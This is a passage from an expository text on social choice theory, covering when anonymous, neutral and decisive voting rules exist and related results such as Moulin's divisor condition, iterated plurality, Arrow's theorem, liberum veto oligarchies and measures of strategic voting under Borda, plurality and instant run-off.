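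Each of the 100 voters belongs to one row and one column, and no voter's position is better than another's. The rule still treats groups unequally, because 19 voters who fill a row and a column have a power that 19 voters scattered around the square do not. Removing every such difference between groups of the same size would make the rule anonymous.

How much these differences matter depends on whether voters who sit together want the same things. If each row is a university department, a united department can win with the support of one person from each of the other nine departments, provided those nine people sit in the same column. A minority of the same size with members in every department but no complete row cannot win.

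Whoever assigns the seats may also have a great deal of power. In the nine-voter rule, four supporters of x win if two of them are in each of two groups, and lose otherwise. Someone who knows how people will vote can therefore choose the result by choosing the groups, as in gerrymandering. Bartholdi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from equity. Assigning the groups at random would prevent this manipulation, but the four supporters of x would still beat the other five in 27 of the 126 possible arrangements, or 21 per cent.

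The six-voter rule always follows the majority when there is one, so none of this applies to it. The same holds for every rule constructed in the proof of Isbell's test. So if an electorate has any equitable decisive rule, it has one that never lets a minority win, and it can avoid ties without accepting small winning coalitions.

The six-voter rule is more vulnerable to an objection about publicity. Christiano's argument for equal votes depends on people being able to see that a procedure treats them as equals. Committee members who learned that the result of a three-to-three vote depends on where F's allies sit would probably suspect that the rule favoured F, and they would have to check ten coalitions to find out that it doesn't.

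## Three or more alternatives: when all four conditions can hold

With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule satisfies all four conditions, so there is no need to weaken anonymity. With three alternatives, an odd number of voters is not always enough, because three voters can form a Condorcet cycle, from which no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner. Whether the four conditions are compatible depends on which numbers divide the number of voters, n.

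### Alternatives that no symmetry moves

Suppose F is anonymous, neutral and decisive, all of X is feasible, and F chooses x under the profile d. Let s be a symmetry of d, meaning a renaming of the alternatives that leaves the number of ballots of each kind unchanged. Neutrality requires F to choose s(x) under the renamed profile sd. But sd contains the same ballots as d, perhaps cast by different voters, so anonymity requires F to choose x again. Therefore s(x) = x, so F can choose only an alternative that every symmetry of the profile leaves in place. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) calls such alternatives fixed points, and we call them "fixed" below.

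The Condorcet cycle with ballots abc, bca and cab has a symmetry that moves all three alternatives, so no single winner is possible.

Now suppose there are two voters, with ballots abc and bac. Swapping a and b turns each ballot into the other and leaves only c fixed, so an anonymous, neutral and decisive rule must choose c, which both voters rank last. The voters disagree only about which of a and b is better, but choosing either one would favour a voter or an alternative.

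Two voters can rank three alternatives in 36 ways, but exchanging ballots and renaming alternatives reduces these to five cases.

| Ballots | Fixed alternatives |
|---|---|
| abc, abc | a, b, c |
| abc, bca | a, b, c |
| abc, acb | a |
| abc, cba | b |
| abc, bac | c |

When the ballots are abc and abc, or abc and bca, there is only the trivial symmetry, so a rule may choose any of the three alternatives in each case. There are therefore 3 × 3 = 9 anonymous, neutral and decisive rules for two voters and three alternatives. All nine choose c from abc and bac, although both voters rank c last. Six of the 36 profiles are of this kind, so if two voters have random rankings, each rule chooses an alternative they both rank last at least one time in six.

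### Sums of divisors

The economist Hervé Moulin determined when every profile has a fixed alternative. If all m alternatives are feasible, an anonymous, neutral and decisive rule exists exactly when m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1, with repeats allowed. Bubboloni and Gori (2015) report in *Symmetric majority social choice functions* that the result is an exercise in Moulin's 1983 book.

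For example, the divisors of 9 greater than 1 are 3 and 9, and their sums are the multiples of 3. Nine voters can therefore have such a rule for four or five alternatives, but not for three or six. Checking the prime divisors of n is enough, because every other divisor greater than 1 is a multiple of a prime divisor.

An example with six voters and five alternatives shows why the condition is necessary. Since 5 = 2 + 3 and both 2 and 3 divide 6, we can split the alternatives into the groups {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Let s swap a with b and rename c as d, d as e and e as c. Applying s repeatedly to the ballot abcde gives badec, abecd, bacde, abdec and baecd before returning to abcde. If the six voters submit these six ballots, s is a symmetry that moves every alternative, so no single winner is possible. In general, the number of steps needed to return to the original ballot is the lowest common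 multiple of the group sizes. This number divides n, so n voters can submit each of the resulting ballots equally often.

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) also proves the converse, that a rule exists whenever m is not such a sum. Let k be the number of symmetries of a profile, including the trivial one. Every nontrivial renaming of the alternatives changes every strict ranking, so the symmetries turn any ballot in the profile into k different ballots, which must all appear equally often in the profile. Therefore k divides n.

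Next, put two alternatives in the same group if some symmetry takes one to the other. For any alternative x, the same number of symmetries take x to each member of its group, so the size of the group divides k and hence n. If no alternative were fixed, every group would have at least two members, and m would be a sum of divisors of n, each greater than 1. So if m is not such a sum, every profile has a fixed alternative.

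We still have to choose among the fixed alternatives consistently. We put two profiles in the same family if exchanging ballots and renaming alternatives can turn one into the other. We then pick one profile from each family and make any one of its fixed alternatives the winner, and renaming determines the winners in the rest of the family. If two renamings lead to the same ballots, they differ only by a symmetry, which leaves the winner in place, so both give the same winner.

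#### Unanimity at no extra cost

The unanimous-winner condition does not make this harder. If every voter ranks x first, x is the only alternative with n first places, so every symmetry leaves it in place. We can therefore construct the rule to choose x in all such profiles.

A result of Xia's confirms this. Given an anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties, one can reduce each choice set to one member without losing either property exactly when every choice set contains a fixed alternative. Consider the rule that returns only x if every voter ranks x first, and otherwise returns all the alternatives. If m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, each of this rule's choice sets contains a fixed alternative, so an anonymous, neutral, decisive and unanimous rule exists.

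Three of the nine rules for two voters satisfy the unanimous-winner condition, since they choose a when both ballots are abc. They still choose c when the ballots are abc and bac, even though both voters rank c last. The condition doesn't apply to those ballots because the voters have different first choices.

### Adding weak Pareto

Weak Pareto excludes c in that case, making the conditions harder to satisfy together. Moulin proved that an anonymous, neutral and decisive rule can satisfy weak Pareto exactly when n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m, or equivalently, when the greatest common divisor of n and m! is 1. Ozkes and Sanver give a short proof that uses one kind of profile and one rule.

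Suppose a prime p divides n and is no greater than m. We can then choose p alternatives and split the voters into p equal groups. The first group ranks the chosen alternatives in the order a₁, a₂, …, a_p, the second in the order a₂, …, a_p, a₁, and so on, each group starting one place later. All voters rank the remaining alternatives below these, in the same order. With nine voters and four alternatives, for example, the profile could contain three ballots each of abcd, bcad and cabd. Weak Pareto excludes d, since everyone prefers a to it. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the number of each ballot unchanged, so none of these three can win either.

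Ozkes and Sanver use iterated plurality to show that the condition is also sufficient. This rule keeps the feasible alternatives with the most first places, deletes the others from the ballots and counts again. It stops when the remaining alternatives all have the same number of first places, and chooses all of them. If k alternatives remain, each has n/k first places, so k must divide n. Since k is at most m, it must be 1 if n has no prime divisor up to m, so the rule is decisive.

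Iterated plurality is anonymous and neutral because it uses only how many first places each alternative gets. Like plurality, it satisfies weak Pareto because a dominated alternative has no first places, so it drops out in the first round.

In the earlier five-voter example, with two ballots abc and one each of bca, cab and cba, a and c tied under plurality. Iterated plurality deletes b and recounts, and c then beats a by three votes to two.

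### Which committees can satisfy the conditions

This table shows when anonymity, neutrality and decisiveness are compatible if all the alternatives are feasible. "Pareto" means a rule can also satisfy weak Pareto, and "unanimity only" means it can satisfy the unanimous-winner condition but not weak Pareto.

| Voters | 2 alternatives | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
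| 2 | No | Unanimity only | No | Unanimity only |
| 3 | Pareto | No | Unanimity only | Unanimity only |
| 4 | No | Unanimity only | No | Unanimity only |
| 5 | Pareto | Pareto | Pareto | No |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |
| 7 | Pareto | Pareto | Pareto | Pareto |
| 8 | No | Unanimity only | No | Unanimity only |
| 9 | Pareto | No | Unanimity only | Unanimity only |

Adding voters or removing alternatives does not always make the conditions easier to satisfy. With three alternatives, a choice function can satisfy all four conditions for five voters but not for six or nine. Three voters can choose decisively among four alternatives but not among three.

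The number of voters here is the number who cast a ballot. If one member of a seven-member committee does not vote, the committee moves from the most favourable row of the table to the least favourable.

#### The seven-voter election

The original seven-voter example, with three ballots abc, two bca and two cba, belongs in one of the favourable cells. Iterated plurality chooses a, which has the most first places, but the conditions also allow b or c. Applying Borda's rule first and using iterated plurality only to break its ties gives a rule that is also anonymous, neutral and decisive, satisfies weak Pareto, and chooses b. Some other rule with the same properties chooses c, since the profile has only the trivial symmetry and each alternative is somebody's first choice.

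With seven voters and three alternatives, there are 792 possible tallies. Renaming the alternatives always changes the tally, so the tallies form 792/6 = 132 families whose members differ only in the names of the alternatives. A neutral rule's choice at one tally determines its choices in the rest of that family. It may choose any of the three alternatives there, except in the four families where everyone has the same first choice. So when all three alternatives are feasible, 3¹²⁸ (about 10⁶¹) rules are anonymous, neutral, unanimous and decisive. When the conditions are compatible, they may therefore do very little to determine the winner.

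Bubboloni and Gori prove that if the number of voters n has no prime divisor less than or equal to the number of alternatives m, every anonymous and neutral rule can be made decisive without losing either property. A committee of seven choosing among six or fewer alternatives could therefore keep Borda's rule, Copeland's rule or minimax and add only a tie-breaking rule.

#### Stronger majority requirements

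Weak Pareto excludes an alternative y only when every voter prefers the same feasible alternative x to it. A stronger condition excludes y whenever at least q of the n voters do, where q is more than half of n. The economist Joseph Greenberg showed that a rule can satisfy this condition whatever the voters' preferences if and only if q is greater than (m − 1)/m times n, where m is the number of alternatives. With seven voters and three alternatives, q must be at least five.

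Bubboloni and Gori report that anonymity and neutrality can again be added exactly when n has no prime divisor up to m. This is easy to see with iterated plurality. Its winner has the most first places in the first round, and so has at least n/m of them. At most (m − 1)/m of the voters can therefore prefer any given alternative to the winner, which is too few to exclude the winner.

In the seven-voter example, five voters prefer b to c, so a requirement of five voters excludes c. Only four prefer b to a, so both a and b remain possible.

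Bubboloni and Gori also consider reversal symmetry, under which the winner must change if every voter reverses their ranking. Iterated plurality violates it. Reversing the seven ballots gives three cba, two acb and two abc, so a, which won before the reversal, wins again with four first places. But other rules satisfy both reversal symmetry and the majority requirement, under exactly the same conditions on n, m and q.

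### Ties that no rule can avoid

When n has a prime divisor up to m, Ozkes and Sanver determine which tie sizes are unavoidable. For every k from 2 to m that divides n, any anonymous and neutral rule that satisfies weak Pareto must sometimes return a tie of size k. Iterated plurality returns ties of only these sizes.

The proof uses the same kind of profile as before, with k groups of voters and k rotating alternatives. Weak Pareto excludes every alternative outside these k. If the rule chooses one of the k, symmetry requires it to choose the next, and so on through all k. A rule for twelve voters and five alternatives must therefore produce two-way, three-way and four-way ties in some profiles, but it can avoid five-way ties. With nine voters and five alternatives, the only ties it must produce are three-way.

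Applying iterated plurality to the alternatives tied under another rule removes ties of unnecessary sizes. With two voters, for example, a three-way tie is never necessary, because three does not divide two. If their rankings are abc and cba, Borda's rule gives each alternative two points and returns all three. Iterated plurality then deletes b, which neither voter ranks first, and leaves a tie between a and c.

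This result concerns the sizes of ties that must occur in some profile, so it does not imply that every tie under iterated plurality is necessary. With the ballots abc and cba, b is fixed and nobody ranks it last, so a rule could choose b alone without violating anonymity, neutrality or weak Pareto. Iterated plurality excludes b because it counts only first places.

### Decisive choices from every feasible set

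Moulin's condition on sums of divisors applies when the whole set X is feasible. But a choice function must also select from smaller feasible sets, and a decisive one must always select a single alternative.

Suppose three voters have the rankings abcd, bcad and cabd. According to the table, an anonymous, neutral and decisive rule exists for three voters and four alternatives. It has to choose d here, although everyone ranks d last. If d is removed, the ballots form a Condorcet cycle and the rule cannot choose a single winner.

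The same happens whenever a prime number p divides n and is no greater than m. Suppose the feasible set contains only the p rotating alternatives from the profile used to prove the theorem about weak Pareto. The symmetry rotates these alternatives but leaves the feasible set unchanged, so F must return all p. The argument doesn't need weak Pareto, because the other alternatives are already unavailable.

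If decisiveness applies to every feasible set, n must therefore have no prime divisor up to m, even if weak Pareto is not required. This condition is also sufficient, because iterated plurality is then decisive on every feasible set. All the "unanimity only" cells in the table become "no". In the remaining cases, weak Pareto adds no further restriction, since iterated plurality satisfies it.

#### Rules that return a ranking

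Research on rules that return a full strict ranking of the alternatives supports this conclusion. In *Anonymous, neutral and reversal symmetric majority rules*, Bubboloni and Gori (2013) report that such a rule can be anonymous and neutral exactly when n has no prime divisor up to m. This result does not require weak Pareto.

A rule that returns a strict ranking also gives a decisive choice function, which picks the highest-ranked alternative in each feasible set. Conversely, a decisive choice function gives a strict ranking if we put its winner from X first, its winner from the remaining alternatives second, and so on. Both constructions preserve anonymity and neutrality, so the two kinds of rule exist for the same numbers of voters and alternatives.

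A strict ranking is harder to produce than a single winner because any non-trivial symmetry prevents it. If the ballots are abc and bac, a rule can choose c as the winner, but it cannot rank a and b strictly without treating them unequally. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves this for chess tournaments, sports leagues and other contests. If a symmetry of the available information swaps two contestants in even one possible case, no procedure for turning tied standings into a strict order can treat all contestants alike. Feys calls this equal treatment "anonymity", but it corresponds to neutrality when the contestants are candidates.

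If a profile has no non-trivial symmetries, nothing prevents the choice of a ranking. The number of symmetries of a profile divides both n and m!, the number of possible renamings. When n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m, only 1 divides both, so every profile has only the trivial symmetry.

Xia connects the two problems by asking when a rule can return an ordered list of the k best alternatives. This is impossible exactly when m can be written as a sum of divisors of n with fewer than k ones. When k = 1, every divisor in the sum must be greater than 1, which is Moulin's condition for a single winner. When k = m, at least one divisor must be greater than 1, which is the condition for a full ranking. Xia's introduction describes this last condition as m being greater than the smallest divisor of n above 1, but it should say "at least" instead of "greater than", since two voters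 cannot always rank two alternatives.

An unordered shortlist can be easier to produce than a single winner. Given the ballots abc and bac, an anonymous and neutral rule can select a and b together, because swapping them leaves the shortlist unchanged. If the rule must return exactly one alternative, it has to choose c, which both voters rank last.

Doğan and Giritligil (2022), in *Anonymous and neutral social choice*, treat choice rules and ranking rules in a single framework and define the largest set of profiles on which each kind of rule exists. The symmetry argument shows that a decisive choice is possible exactly where some alternative is fixed by every symmetry of the profile, and a strict ranking exactly where the only symmetry is the trivial one.

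An anonymous and neutral ranking rule can also follow large majorities. *Symmetric majority rules* (2015) considers rules that respect all majorities of at least q voters, for every q at which those majorities do not form a cycle. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 67, 68 and 65 per cent, for example, such a rule ignores the 65 per cent majority and returns abc. An anonymous and neutral rule of this kind exists for exactly the same numbers of voters and alternatives as before.

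### How rare the possible cases are

For three or four alternatives, a rule can satisfy all the conditions, including weak Pareto, only if n is odd and not divisible by 3. One number in three meets this requirement. For ten alternatives, n must not be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, which leaves 8 numbers in 35. If n is greater than 1, there must be more voters than alternatives, since n has a prime divisor no larger than itself. A committee that can choose its own size could pick a prime number larger than any number of alternatives it expects to face, though this would depend on every member attending.

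Giving up weak Pareto allows more cases when n is a power of a prime. For instance, two, four or eight voters can then choose decisively among any odd number of alternatives. However, Campbell and Kelly (2015) show in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* that only finitely many values of m are possible if n has two or more different prime divisors.

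The four conditions can hold together only if the number of alternatives is not a sum of prime factors of n, the number of voters, with repeats allowed. If n has two different prime factors p and q, these sums include every whole number greater than pq − p − q. For 15 voters, the primes are 3 and 5, so this limit is 7, and the only possible numbers of alternatives are 2, 4 and 7. For 10 voters, the only possible number is 3. If n is a multiple of 6, no number of alternatives works, because sums of 2 and 3 include every whole number from 2 upwards.

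#### Choosing from the bottom half

The cases gained by giving up weak Pareto have little value. Campbell and Kelly prove that if m is greater than the smallest prime divisor of n, every anonymous, neutral and decisive rule sometimes chooses an alternative that everyone ranks near the bottom. Ozkes and Sanver state this more precisely as an alternative in the bottom half of every voter's ranking.

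We can construct such a profile by extending the example in which two voters had to accept c. Let p be the smallest prime divisor of n, and let r be the remainder when m is divided by p. If r were zero, m would be a sum of copies of p and no rule would exist. Put r alternatives at the bottom of every ballot in the same order. Divide the others into groups of p, and let the voters rotate the alternatives within each group. This rotation is a symmetry that moves every alternative except the bottom r, so the winner must be one of those r. Since r is less than p and m is at least p + r, the bottom r are fewer than half of the alternatives.

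Nine voters choosing among 100 alternatives would in some profiles have to accept the one they all ranked last, because dividing 100 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. Such a rule would be hard to defend as fair when the committee could return a tie instead.

#### Incomplete ballots and large electorates

All these results assume that every voter ranks every alternative. Xia proves that the conditions become incompatible much more often if voters may rank only some alternatives. In that case, when the number of alternatives m is five, or seven or more, no anonymous, neutral and decisive rule exists for any number of voters n of at least m²/2.

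The conditions can conflict even with seven voters and five alternatives, a favourable case in the table. Suppose one voter names only a, one only b and one only c, while two name only d and two name only e. Rotating a, b and c and swapping d and e moves every alternative but leaves the number of ballots of each kind unchanged, so a rule that treats all voters and all alternatives alike cannot choose a single winner. Xia's theorem also applies to New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, in which nearly a million voters could each rank up to five of 13 candidates. No voting rule could have guaranteed a single winner in that election while treating all voters and all candidates alike.

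But in an electorate of that size, the problematic profiles are very unlikely. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* shows that if voters submit full rankings independently and all rankings are equally likely, the chance that no alternative is fixed shrinks with the number of voters n at least as fast as 1/n² for three alternatives and 1/n⁶ for four.

With three alternatives, no alternative is fixed only if equal numbers of voters cast the ballots abc, bca and cab, and equal numbers cast acb, cba and bac. The chance of this falls from 5.6 per cent with three voters to 0.9 per cent with nine and about 1 in 11,000 with 99. The incompatibility therefore matters in practice mainly for small committees. A large electorate still needs a provision for such ties but will almost never use it.

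## Adding consistency between choices and resistance to strategic voting

With seven voters and all three alternatives feasible, about 10⁶¹ rules are anonymous, neutral, unanimous and decisive. Many of these rules behave strangely. A rule may choose a from a, b and c but switch to b when c is no longer available, because none of the four conditions relates choices from sets of different sizes. A voter may also get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking. Conditions that exclude such behaviour are far more restrictive than the original four.

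### Consistency conditions

- Contraction consistency, or alpha: an alternative chosen from a set is also chosen from every subset that contains it.
- Expansion consistency, or gamma: an alternative chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from their union.
- Independence of infeasible alternatives: if every voter ranks the members of A in the same order in two profiles, F chooses the same alternatives from A in both.

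Alpha and gamma relate choices from different feasible sets under the same ballots, whereas independence relates choices from the same feasible set under different ballots. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) points out that some writers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for alpha and others use it for Arrow's original condition, which is the one called independence here. Dasgupta and Maskin use the term for alpha, following the mathematician John Nash.

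In the original seven-voter election (three ballots abc, two bca and two cba), plurality violates alpha because it chooses a from the full set but only b from the pair of a and b. It also violates gamma because it chooses b from both pairs that contain b but not from their union.

| Rule | Alpha | Gamma | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality or Borda, recounted for each feasible set | No | No | Yes |
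| Borda, keeping the original totals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith set | No | Yes | Yes |

Sen proved that, for a given profile, F satisfies alpha and gamma exactly when its choices come from a single relation "at least as good as". F chooses from any feasible set the alternatives that are at least as good as all the others. If F is decisive, alpha alone is enough, and the relation is a strict ranking. Choices from pairs cannot form a cycle because, under alpha, an alternative that F chooses from three must also win against each of the other two.

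### A Condorcet cycle against alpha

Majority rule on pairs produces a cycle when the ballots are abc, bca and cab. If F follows these majorities and chooses a from all three alternatives, alpha requires it to choose a from the pair of a and c, but F chooses c from that pair. Choosing b or c from the triple violates alpha in the same way. So does choosing a tie, because alpha applies to every member of the choice set.

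This argument does not require the rule to follow the majority. As Holliday and colleagues observe, a rule that is anonymous, neutral and decisive on pairs must side with the two voters in all three contests here or with the one voter in all three. Siding with the one voter also produces a cycle, in the opposite direction.

With seven voters, however, alpha is compatible with all four conditions if F need not follow majorities. F can rank the alternatives by their original Borda totals, break any ties anonymously and neutrally (which is always possible with seven voters), and choose the highest-ranked feasible alternative. This rule violates independence. Iterated plurality satisfies independence and all four conditions but violates alpha. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can satisfy alpha, independence and all four conditions.

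### Arrow's theorem for choice functions

Suppose there are at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, who may submit any rankings. Suppose also that F satisfies independence and weak Pareto, and that each profile has one transitive social ranking, possibly with ties, from which F always chooses the highest feasible alternatives. Then some voter is a dictator, meaning that F never chooses y when x is feasible and the dictator prefers x to y. Grossi suggests reading the theorem as characterising dictatorship, just as May's theorem characterises majority rule.

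The proof is about decisive coalitions, which are those whose preference for x over y prevails whenever all their members share it. Weak Pareto makes the coalition of all voters decisive.

A coalition S that prevails over one pair when everyone else disagrees is decisive over every pair. Suppose the group ranks x above y when everyone in S prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Let the members of S rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The group ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by weak Pareto, so it ranks x above z. This holds however the voters outside S rank x and z, so by independence the group ranks x above z whenever everyone in S does. Similar arguments extend this power to every other pair.

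Now split a decisive coalition into two parts, S and T, and give the voters the ballots of a Condorcet cycle.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| S | x y z |
| T | y z x |
| Everyone else | z x y |

S and T together are decisive and prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. If the group also ranks y above x, then T is decisive, because only T prefers y to x. Otherwise x ranks at least as high as y and therefore above z. Only S prefers x to z, so S is decisive. Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single voter, who is the dictator.

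A dictatorship violates anonymity when there are two or more voters. So anonymity, weak Pareto, independence and a single transitive ranking are incompatible for any such number of voters, and the divisibility conditions that mattered for the original four conditions no longer make a difference. The argument does not use neutrality or decisiveness.

#### Independence or a single ranking

In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Allan Gibbard (2014) attributes the impossibility mainly to combining independence with "fixity", the assumption that one social preference determines the choice whichever options are available. He argues that Arrow's own case for independence undermines fixity.

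Part of Arrow's case was that a group cannot observe preferences about options it doesn't have. But if b is available, the group can observe what people think of b and may find this useful in comparing a with c, so that comparison could reasonably change when b becomes available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Gerry Mackie. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so opinions of him were as observable as any others, yet Arrow's conditions prevent a rule from using them to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush.

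This is a good reason to abandon the single ranking and keep independence, as the recounted versions of plurality and Borda's rule do, but a losing candidate can then change the result. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, prefers to weaken independence, which he considers stronger than necessary to exclude such spoilers. He also objects that independence makes a rule insensitive to how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. The original Borda totals partly reflect the strength of these preferences, since they depend on how many alternatives each voter places between a and c.

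### Oligarchies and vetoes

A group might be indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, but prefer a to c. Frederic Schick proposed allowing this to avoid Arrow's theorem. The group's strict preferences must still be transitive, and F chooses every feasible alternative that the group does not rank below another feasible one.

Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, proves that the remaining conditions then lead to a "liberum veto oligarchy", a name that recalls any deputy's right to block decisions in the old Polish parliament. There is a unique set of voters, the oligarchs, such that if they all prefer x to y, the group ranks x above y. Each oligarch also has a veto, so if even one prefers x to y, the group never ranks y above x.

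The last step of Arrow's proof fails here because the group may be indifferent between x and y, in which case neither S nor T need be decisive. But the voters common to any two decisive coalitions still form a decisive coalition. Suppose everyone in one coalition prefers x to y, everyone in the other prefers y to z, and only their common members prefer x to z. The group then ranks x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. So there is a smallest decisive coalition, and its members are the oligarchs. If the group ranked y above x although an oligarch preferred x, the voters who preferred y would form a decisive coalition without that oligarch, which is impossible.

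Under anonymity, if one voter has a veto, so does everyone else. When rankings are strict, F must therefore choose every alternative that no other feasible alternative dominates. An example in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* by Duddy and Piggins (2016) amounts to the ballots abc, bac and acb. Everyone prefers a to c, so F excludes c. The second voter's veto prevents F from excluding b, so F returns a tie between a and b.

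This rule satisfies alpha, gamma, independence, anonymity, neutrality and weak Pareto, but it is almost never decisive. A voter's first choice is always undominated, so F chooses a single alternative only if everyone ranks it first. If seven voters rank three alternatives at random, the probability of this is 1/729. When 99 voters submit abc and one submits cba, F returns all three alternatives. Gibbard, whom Duddy and Piggins quote, wrote that under such a system "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

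Duddy and Piggins suggest letting social preference come in degrees. If two of three voters prefer a to b, for example, the group prefers a to b to degree 2/3. One dissenter can then keep the degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. The group still needs a way to turn these degrees into a choice.

Alpha and gamma require only that the group's strict preferences contain no cycles. For seven voters and three alternatives, Greenberg's requirement of five votes to exclude an alternative prevents cycles without giving anyone a veto, but it still permits ties. When there are more alternatives than voters, a theorem that *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* takes from David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks implies that a neutral rule satisfying weak Pareto, independence, alpha and gamma must give some voter a veto.

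### Spoilers and ties with four alternatives

Gamma is easier to accept than alpha because it is compatible with majority rule on pairs. The Smith set and Split Cycle both satisfy it, but they return more ties than minimax or Beat Path. Holliday and colleagues prove that even a much weaker condition than gamma makes some loss of decisiveness unavoidable.

The condition called binary gamma requires that if F chooses x from A, and chooses only x from the pair of x and y, then F still chooses x when y is added to A. Plurality voting violated this condition in Florida in 2000 if, as polls suggest, Gore would have beaten Bush without Nader in the race. Gore would also have beaten Nader head-to-head, but he lost when all three ran.

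According to their theorem, no anonymous and neutral rule for up to four alternatives satisfies both binary gamma and quasi-resoluteness, which requires a single winner whenever all the pairwise margins differ.

| Majority preference | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over d | 2 |
| c over a | 4 |
| a over b | 6 |
| b over c | 8 |
| d over c | 10 |
| d over b | 12 |

Forty-two ballots are enough to produce these margins. The ballots abcd and dcab, for instance, add 2 to the margin of a over b and cancel out on every other pair.

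Among a, b and c, minimax chooses a, whose worst defeat is by 4. Among a, c and d, it chooses d, whose worst defeat is by 2. Since a beats d and d beats b, any rule that makes these two choices must also choose both a and d from the full set to satisfy binary gamma. Split Cycle chooses both, so it violates quasi-resoluteness, while minimax violates binary gamma by choosing only d.

A different rule might settle the three-way cycles differently, so this example alone does not prove the theorem. Checking every profile is impractical, since six voters and four alternatives already give 24⁶ = 191,102,976 profiles. Holliday and colleagues first considered rules that depend only on the margins. They wrote a logical formula that could be true only if a suitable rule of this kind existed. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether such a formula can be true, found that it could not. They also verified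 an encoding of the problem in the proof-checking language Lean.

To extend the result to all rules, they assigned a standard profile to each possible set of margins. Applying any rule F to these profiles gives a new rule that depends only on margins. They chose the profiles so that the new rule inherits anonymity, neutrality, binary gamma and quasi-resoluteness from F. No rule that depends only on margins has all four properties, so no rule F can have them all either.

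With three alternatives there is no conflict, because minimax satisfies all the conditions. The conflict with four alternatives requires at least 11 voters. Four alternatives form six pairs, and the margins are all odd or all even, so if all six margins differ, the largest must be at least 11. With fewer voters, quasi-resoluteness never applies to four alternatives.

Holliday and colleagues also consider a condition that allows ties but requires that adding y to A not increase the number of winners if y loses to some alternative that F chooses from A. For up to five alternatives, but not for six, some F satisfies this condition along with binary gamma, anonymity and neutrality while choosing a single winner in every two-way race with unequal votes.

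### Voting strategically

F is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only help the alternative the voter likes less. With three or more alternatives, Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a decisive and unanimous rule that allows voters any rankings is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

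So decisiveness, unanimity, anonymity and strategy-proofness are incompatible for any electorate of two or more.

The theorem follows from Arrow's. Suppose F is strategy-proof and the winner changes from x to y when one voter changes their ballot. The voter's old ballot must rank x above y, since otherwise a voter with that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. Similarly, the new ballot must rank y above x. A winner can therefore lose only if some voter moves another alternative above it.

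This lets us construct a social ranking. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of every ballot without changing their order, and see which one F chooses. The result depends only on how the voters rank x and y, and agrees with any unanimous preference. Moving three alternatives to the top in the same way shows that the ranking is transitive. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator, and F must always select the dictator's first choice.

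#### A false ballot and its price

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, give an example that works with thirteen voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a b c d |
| 1 | d a b c |
| 3 | b c d a |
| 3 | c d a b |
| 5 | d c b a |

The Borda totals are 8 for a, 17 for b, 26 for c and 27 for d, so d wins. The first voter, who ranks d last, can submit cabd instead. This gives c two more points, and c wins by 28 to 27.

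The voter could also have made c win by finding two allies to cast the truthful ballot abcd, since each such ballot gives c one point and d none. Under instant run-off, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, the same false ballot also changes the winner from d to c. But the voter would need twelve allies with truthful ballots to guarantee a result at least as good as c, however the rule breaks ties.

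Berker and colleagues measure a rule's vulnerability to strategic voting by the number of additional truthful ballots a voter needs, in the worst case, to do as well as with the best false one. They obtain the following results for n voters and m alternatives.

| Rule | General result | 1,001 voters, 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Minimax | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | About 751 |
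| Instant run-off | n − 1 | 1,000 |

They also prove that no anonymous rule under which every alternative can win guarantees a number below m − 2 for electorates of every size. By this measure, Borda's rule is the best possible for large electorates. In small committees with many alternatives, plurality can do better.

This may seem surprising, because Borda's rule is notorious for strategic voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Iain McLean's warning of "gross manipulability" when a third alternative can affect the comparison of two others. That warning is compatible with the result of Berker and colleagues, who measure how much a false ballot can achieve, not how often one helps or how easily voters can find one. Their result therefore gives little reassurance to a group worried about frequent small manipulations.

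Voters often know too little to lie safely. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2023), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, consider an honest voter who learns only who won. The voter regrets telling the truth if some other ballot would have done at least as well in every case consistent with that result, and better in some. Plurality and Borda's rule can cause this regret. Fallback bargaining with a fixed list for breaking ties never does if n is at least m − 1 or divides m − 1. This rule is anonymous, unanimous and decisive, but the list violates neutrality. Lotteries are another way to resist strategic voting, but they leave the result partly to chance.

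### Single-peaked preferences

The theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite assume that voters may have any rankings, but sometimes the alternatives have a natural order. Suppose a, b and c are low, medium and high budgets. A ranking is single-peaked if the voter likes budgets less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. This allows abc, bac, bca and cba but excludes acb and cab, which put the medium budget last.

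The ballots in the original seven-voter election are all single-peaked. From lowest to highest, the voters' favourites are a, a, a, b, b, c and c. The median rule chooses the middle one, b.

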